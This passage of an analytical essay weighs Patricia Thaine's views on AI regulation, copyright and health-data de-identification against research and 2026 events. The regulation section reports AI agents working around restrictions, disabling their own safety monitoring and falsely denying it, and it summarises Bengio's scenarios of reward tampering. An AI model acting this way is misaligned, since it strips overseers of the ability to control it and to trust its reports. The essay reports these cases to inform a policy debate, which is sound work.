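Thaine wants regulation to focus on present harms such as bias and privacy violations. In her late 2023 LinkedIn article, "Thoughts on AI Regulation", she called it "utterly absurd" to regulate to prevent rogue AI. She thought the same of pausing or regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, to prevent existential risk. The podcast host Debra Farber read the article's main lines aloud in their January interview.

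She asked listeners to imagine an AI that writes code and breaks into devices faster than people can respond. She argued that rules constrain only those who care about them. Any state or large enough criminal organization could build such a system, she said, because it would mainly take computing power and the know-how would spread through research and theft. She thought the only real protection would be AI that could fight back. Farber objected that this would be an arms race. Thaine replied that cybersecurity already is one, and that laws had done little to stop viruses and fraud. She would not comment on whether rogue AI was possible.

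The AI researcher François Chollet shared her doubts about regulating the models themselves. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet called limits on model size or computing power "pointless" and compared them to limiting the number of transistors in electronics.

The podcast's notes recommend *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, in which the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the opposing case in May 2023. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so computers should eventually be able to learn as well as people do. They would then surpass people, because software can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any person. He writes that researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the right ones. A system smarter than all humans could do catastrophic harm if its goals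 did not fully include human wellbeing.

Bengio agrees with Thaine that a malicious builder is a danger. Once a recipe is public, he writes, one genocidal person with the skills and hardware could be enough. He therefore wants national laws and international treaties to restrict access. He proposed starting with a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Rival states might agree to this because a rogue AI would threaten all of them, just as the shared threat of nuclear weapons led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate.

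His other scenarios involve no malice. An army could tell an AI to destroy an enemy's computer systems, and the AI might come to treat people as obstacles. A system might learn to tamper with its reward signal and then put protecting that signal above everything else. Competition makes such accidents more likely, because companies and armies gain an advantage by giving their systems more autonomy. Thaine's argument doesn't address these cases, in which the developers may be willing to follow a safety rule.

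A rule can help even if criminals ignore it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 organizations can build a dangerous system and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If 17 of them obey a rule that cuts their risk to 0.2% each, the overall chance falls to about 6%, even though the other three have changed nothing.

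The comparison with computer viruses is also weak. Anyone can write a virus on a laptop, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies make, and governments can control their sale. The United States has restricted exports of its best chips to China since 2022. Chinese labs have still built strong models, including the DeepSeek model that reproduced Enron email addresses, so the controls probably delay a determined state without stopping it. A delay would still help Thaine's plan, because defensive AI has to be at least roughly as good as whatever it defends against.

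Thaine's case is stronger on a point that Bengio mostly passes over. A rogue AI would have to defeat people who also have powerful AI, and he does not explain why the rogue system would win. But this is a reason to invest in defence as well as regulation. Bengio also rejects the choice between addressing present and future harms, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he argues for one set of rules to cover both.

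Events in October 2026 supported Bengio's point about accidents. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied having done it. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal, and they were far from catastrophic. But both are established companies that regulators can easily reach, and both accidentally lost control of their agents.

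Better evidence for Thaine came the following month. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. A new rule for leading developers would do little about open models that people have already downloaded. The agency added that these were familiar attacks made faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. That counts against her claim that only AI can stop AI, at least for now. It fits better with her advice at the end of the podcast, where she cited a Microsoft report to say that basics such as two-factor authentication get a company 95% of the way.

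### Copyright

On the same podcast, Thaine predicted that copyright would change the AI industry as much as Napster and Spotify had changed music. Napster let people swap songs for free until a court order shut it down in 2001, and Spotify later built a business on paying for music. She said authors and other creators could earn money in a similar way if developers could work out which sources a model's output came from. Farber worried that AI companies would keep too much of this money, as she thought app stores do with their 30% cut. Thaine suggested that regulation could help.

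It is hard to measure how much each work contributes to a model's answers. Spotify can count how often people play each song and divide the money accordingly. A developer can trace a passage that a model repeats word for word, but most answers draw a little on a huge number of texts, and there is no equivalent of a play count for dividing the credit. Creators could instead be paid for access to their work, which doesn't require tracing individual answers. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in this way in July 2023.

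Thaine had also wondered how ChatGPT differed from Google, which makes money from other people's pages too. She decided that Google gives something back by naming its sources and sending them readers. Chatbots that search the web now link to pages as well, which narrows the difference, but not for what a model learned in training. She said Private AI checks that it has a suitable licence for all the code and data it uses. That had been the normal way to develop software until recently, and she found it "a little bit odd" that the industry had moved away from it.

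## Enterprise adoption, trust and health data, 2023 to 2026

Interviewers also asked Thaine, who runs a start-up herself, what companies should build with the new language models. In TechFinitive's *Patricia Thaine, Private AI*, published in September 2023, she advised founders to "only jump on waves if it fits your vision". Her company had launched PrivateGPT during the surge of interest in ChatGPT, but the product was mostly a new use of the company's existing detection software.

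Thaine said on Armilla AI's podcast in March 2024 that a company's core product should not rely entirely on another company. A product that works only with GPT-4 could fail if the supplier raised its prices or went bankrupt, so she would want to know whether it can switch to another model.

Being able to switch doesn't give a company an edge, because its competitors can switch too. Thaine expected the lasting advantage to come from data, especially in industries where the data is highly specialized. She said that if she were investing, she would first ask about a company's data strategy. A chat agent built on GPT might earn its makers a few hundred thousand dollars, but she doubted it would suit venture investors without something more, such as unusual data or an exceptional interface.

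This advice is in some tension with her views on privacy. A bank's or hospital's most distinctive data is usually about its customers or patients, and data minimization means keeping less of it. Her solution is de-identification, which works if it preserves the valuable part of the data.

Thaine compared the excitement about language models with that about blockchain, which people had tried to apply to everything before they learned what it was good for. She predicted "maybe a bit of a burst" followed by growth in the uses that worked.

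### Buyers after ChatGPT

Thaine told Brett that Private AI found its first customer in 2020 "by pure chance". Someone she was talking to had a friend who urgently needed to remove personal details for a client, and the friend's company was using an early version of the software within two weeks. When she spoke to Brett, apparently in early 2023, ChatGPT had led to some enquiries for Private AI, but she thought most people were still too surprised by it to think hard about privacy.

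A year later she described the change to Armilla AI as "a lot less outbound, a lot more inbound". Buyers were approaching the company, and its staff spent less time explaining why privacy mattered. Law firms and HR departments had become more interested, while hospitals and insurers had always understood the problem. She gave no sales figures. She told Brett that her company had also roughly quadrupled in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year, so chatbots were not the original source of the company's growth.

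In MaRS's interview *This Toronto company is working to keep our data private*, Thaine said business leaders were on the same learning curve as they had been with cloud computing. She replied "Absolutely not" when asked whether society knew what could go wrong. This is apparently the interview that the Toronto Star carried on 1 March 2024.

Her evidence on bias was still at an early stage at the time of the same interview. She said Private AI was running experiments to see how far removing quasi-identifiers reduces bias. Four weeks later, on Armilla's podcast, she described the reduction as a finding.

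She also told MaRS that Canada lacked investors willing to back ideas early, and people experienced in taking a company from its second big funding round to the stock market. She worried most about interns and other beginners, who would find it harder to get a first job as AI raised the standard they had to beat. That April she discussed Canada's prospects again in The Future Economy, in a piece Private AI lists as "How Canada Can Win in AI".

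### How accurate is the software?

Thaine advised vendors to give engineers detailed figures for accuracy and speed, explain why the problem is hard and never hide behind trade secrets. Her own company's accuracy claims don't fully meet that standard.

Thaine told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast in January 2024 that Private AI aims for more than 99% accuracy with its customers. She described this as a process, since the software works best on text similar to what it has already seen. She also said the company had repeatedly found its system more accurate than people, but would have to commit proper resources to turn that finding into a research paper.

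The comparison with people is plausible, partly because people are not very good at removing identifiers. In 2008, Ishna Neamatullah and colleagues found that a program using word lists and simple patterns did this better than a single human reader on nurses' notes, so beating a person is a modest achievement for software in 2024.

The 99% figure is harder to interpret. In *Independent Review Certifies Private AI's PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable*, Private AI reports that its model missed less than 1% of personal information "as a percentage of total word" on a test set of 109,000 words. A footnote defines the company's advertised "99.5%+ accuracy" in the same way, using 268,000 words of its own test data. Most words in any text are not personal information, so dividing by all of them makes the error look small. The share of personal details that the software misses is

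missed words as a share of all words ÷ personal words as a share of all words

If 5% of the words in a call transcript are personal, a program that found none of them would score 95% on this measure. A program that scored 99.5% could still miss a tenth of the personal words.

| Personal words as a share of the text | Share of them missed at a score of 99.5% | Share missed at a score of 99% |
|---|---|---|
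| 2% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |

These are worst cases, because the company claims to do better than 99.5% and 99%. But a hospital would want to know the software's recall (the proportion of personal details it finds) and precision (the proportion of flagged items that really are personal).

### The Armilla certificate

The 109,000-word test comes from a review by Armilla, a Toronto company that assesses AI products and arranges insurance for them. Thaine said on Armilla's podcast that customers spent a lot of time testing her software, and that a third party's report shortened the process because "this isn't just us saying it". The host, Karthik Ramakrishnan, is Armilla's chief executive and introduced her as a good friend. The two companies were already working together on the certificate.

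Private AI engaged Armilla AI to review its model for redacting personally identifiable information (PII) and supplied some of the test data, according to Armilla's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (September 2024). Armilla added its own data and data from outside sources. It also introduced spelling mistakes and scanning errors into some of the text, and found that the model's performance fell only in proportion to the severity of the errors. It found no significant difference in how well the model detected names from different demographic groups. Armilla measured precision and recall, but neither company's announcement gives the results.

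Armilla AI had a commercial reason to want a good result. Its case study *PII Redaction Vendor* describes an unnamed client whose testimonial matches Thaine's, and lists a seal and a report for use in "marketing and sales collateral" among what the client received. The review is stronger evidence than the vendor's own claims, but much weaker than an independent comparison.

The warranty that came with it is better evidence, because insurers don't usually back a product they expect to fail. Swiss Re, Chaucer and Greenlight Re back a promise to compensate customers if the software underperforms. The announcements don't say how badly it must perform before the insurers would pay, and any payment would go to the customer, not to the people whose details had leaked.

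### Comparisons with other tools

Thaine told TechFinitive that her main competitors were Amazon's Comprehend, Google's DLP, Microsoft's Presidio and whatever customers had built themselves. She said Private AI had always performed best when customers tried the products side by side. In its listing on the software marketplace G2, the company now claims less than half the error rate of the three named tools on "real-world data". It has also published its own benchmark, *The Specialization Gap*. Customer trials are a fair test because the customer chooses the text, but the reports of who won them come from the vendor.

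OpenAI has since released a competing tool, Privacy Filter. On a standard benchmark, it found 98.04% of the personal details, and 94.04% of the items it flagged were personal. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they address the buyer's two questions. If 5% of the words in a text were personal and a program missed 2% of those, it would score 99.9% on Private AI's measure. The companies tested on different text, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's tool is better, but it does show that a buyer can learn little from the "99.5%" figure.

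Another result from OpenAI, a competitor, supports Thaine's long-standing argument that software has to learn the oddities of each kind of text. On text from a specialized field, Privacy Filter at first reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 54%. A small amount of further training on that kind of text raised the score to 96%. This also suggests that a customer with some labelled examples can now close much of the gap without years of data collection.

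### The turn to health care

In 2023 Thaine wanted Private AI to become a privacy layer for any software, on any device. Graciano's *PAI Goes All In on Healthcare and Life Sciences* (2025), posted on the company's site on 15 August, announced that the company was shifting its focus to hospitals, drug companies and the firms that run their trials. It described Private AI as a leader in "unstructured data extraction", which puts more weight on what customers can get out of the data than on what the software removes.

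Also on 15 August, Graciano announced in *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO* (2025) that the company's new chief executive was Jonathan Niednagel, who had spent two decades building up software companies. TWIML AI had still introduced Thaine as chief executive on 28 January 2025, so she left the post between those dates, probably close to August. She is now the company's chair.

That October Thaine began hosting *The Data Frontier Podcast*, a series of interviews mostly about health data. The first episode opens with the idea that health care "moves at the speed of trust" and that trust is now the bottleneck. One of her two guests, Michael Lynch, was a product manager at Providence, a US hospital group that uses her company's software. The episode also covers another obstacle: a single COVID report could express "negative" in more than 40 ways, which can leave a hospital unable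 to count its negative tests.

In November she asked Ashley Girgis of the Terry Fox Research Institute and Vinod Subramanian of MedAdvisor Solutions why patient consent is the foundation of everything. The question is awkward for a de-identification company because much of de-identification's appeal is that US health privacy rules let hospitals use properly de-identified records without asking the patients. A patient who objects to a drug company studying her records may still object after her name is removed.

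The December episode was about who owns health data. Jim St. Clair, who works on public health technology, and Eric Sutherland, a health economist at the OECD, discussed why patient ownership may become inevitable and how to balance individual rights against public health. Ownership normally includes the right to take something back, but once a hospital has removed every link between a record and a patient, nobody can find the record to return it.

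In February 2026, Anyi Li of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center discussed messy records and described Woollie, a language model trained on nearly 40,000 radiology notes. It classifies whether a cancer is progressing with 91 to 92% accuracy. Li said duplicated passages in clinical notes confuse language models. Duplication also makes privacy harder to protect, because software has to catch a patient's name in every copy. Li also argued that a general model that looks up records can sometimes be cheaper and faster than a specially trained one. This weakens the case for training on private data but not Thaine's claim that the data itself is the advantage, because the general model still needs records to look up.

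### Limina and the people behind the software

Thaine explained the company's new position in HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026), a podcast released on 27 April. Private AI had become Limina because the old name kept attracting requests for language models that run on a customer's own servers, which the company does not sell. Thaine had spent much of 2024 telling buyers that hosting a model in-house does not ensure privacy.

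Her main argument to HLTH was that 80 to 90% of health data is unstructured and most organizations don't know what sensitive details are in it. She had given the same range for companies in general in 2023 and 2024, so it looks like a rule of thumb rather than a measurement of hospitals. Graciano goes further, saying health experts see "only 20% of the story". But a hospital's structured fields include diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, so they may hold far more than a fifth of the useful information even if they take up less than a fifth of the storage.

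According to HLTH, Providence has used the software since the company's early days to train chatbots for patients and doctors safely. This is a good use of de-identification, because developers can train a chatbot to answer questions about side effects without knowing who asked them. Thaine said that having to send data to a cloud provider is a dealbreaker for many health systems. Being able to run the software in-house is an advantage over Amazon's and Google's services, but hospitals can also run Presidio in-house because it is open source.

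Thaine has become more candid about the work involved. In 2023 she told TechFinitive that customers could add Private AI's products with "just a few lines of code". By 2026 she was telling HLTH that a mature programme needs statisticians, product teams, IT, governance staff and lawyers. Both can be true, because installing the software is the easy part. Someone still has to decide which details to keep, and a statistician has to estimate how easily an outsider could identify a patient from them.

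### The 0.04% target

HLTH gives the statisticians' target as a re-identification risk below 0.04%, which would mean fewer than 40 people in a set of 100,000 patients.

Thaine was already citing this figure in 2021 as the acceptable risk under US health privacy rules. Those rules set no percentage for either of the two de-identification routes described in HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Safe Harbor relies on the fixed list of identifiers, and Expert Determination requires only that the risk be "very small", according to Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019).

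The number probably comes from Latanya Sweeney, the researcher who identified Governor Weld's medical record. In 2007 she told a federal advisory committee that about 0.04% of people could be re-identified from data that met the Safe Harbor standard. She was estimating what the rule achieved, but people later began to treat her figure as a limit. It is also an average. Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin estimated in 2010 that between 0.01% and 0.25% of the population would be unique in Safe Harbor data, depending on the state.

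Regulators elsewhere do recommend a numerical limit. For clinical trial reports published by drug companies, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a maximum risk of 0.09, or 9%. That is 225 times Thaine's target, but the two figures measure different things.

The 9% limit applies to the most exposed person in the data and corresponds to a minimum cell size of 11, since 1 in 11 is about 9%. Sweeney's figure is the share of all patients who can be singled out. If 39 patients in a file of 100,000 each have a unique combination of details, and everyone else shares theirs with many others, the file meets the 0.04% target. But it fails the European test, because an attacker who knows those details can identify each of the 39 with certainty.

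Now suppose every patient belongs to a group of exactly 20. Nobody is unique, so none counts towards Sweeney's percentage, and the highest individual risk is 5%, which passes the European test. But if 0.04% means each patient's chance of being correctly identified, the risk is 125 times too high. Every group would need 2,500 people, and few hospitals have that many patients of the same age with the same rare disease. A hospital that adopts Thaine's target therefore has to specify which of these risks it is measuring.

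### Language models as detectives

All of these calculations assume that the statistician knows which details an attacker could use. That is manageable in a table with ten columns, but harder in free text, because any detail could be a clue and language models are good at combining clues.

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2023 with comments by real Reddit users. Language models inferred traits such as location, income and sex, and the best model's first guess was right 85% of the time. Running the comments through a commercial anonymization tool first did not protect the users well. A person's city is the kind of quasi-identifier the tool was supposed to remove, although guessing it is not the same as identifying the person.

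In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists. The following month, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University reported that ordinary chatbots with web search could link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published research. Some links identified one person, while others only narrowed the search to a paper's list of authors. Even if nobody could trace any of the other 101 scientists, 6 out of 125 is 4.8%, or 120 times Thaine's target. Scientists are unusually easy to identify, though, because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names.

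In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a larger study. They built a system that extracts clues from a pseudonymous person's posts, searches a second set of profiles for similar people, and has a language model compare the best candidates. In their best test, it found 68% of the correct matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. For every 1,000 people with a profile to find, that means about 680 correct identifications and 76 false ones. The best older method found almost none of the correct matches at the same reliability.

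Patients don't post their clinical notes online, so an attacker usually has much less to compare them with. In the closest evidence for hospitals, also from 2026, Lavender Jiang and colleagues at New York University removed the Safe Harbor identifiers from clinical notes and showed that a language model could still help re-identify individual patients. Even a diagnosis alone gave the model some information about a patient's neighbourhood. Better detection software cannot solve this by deleting diagnoses, because they are what medical researchers most need to keep.

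These results don't prove that the re-identification rate for Limina's customers exceeds 0.04%, since none of the researchers tested its software on hospital records. But a hospital could run such a test itself by drawing patients at random, giving their de-identified notes to a language model with web search and any other records an attacker might plausibly have, and counting how many patients it names correctly. If the model names none, the true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of patients tested, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 0.04%, the hospital would have to test about 7,500 patients without the model naming any of them correctly, and repeat the test as models improve.
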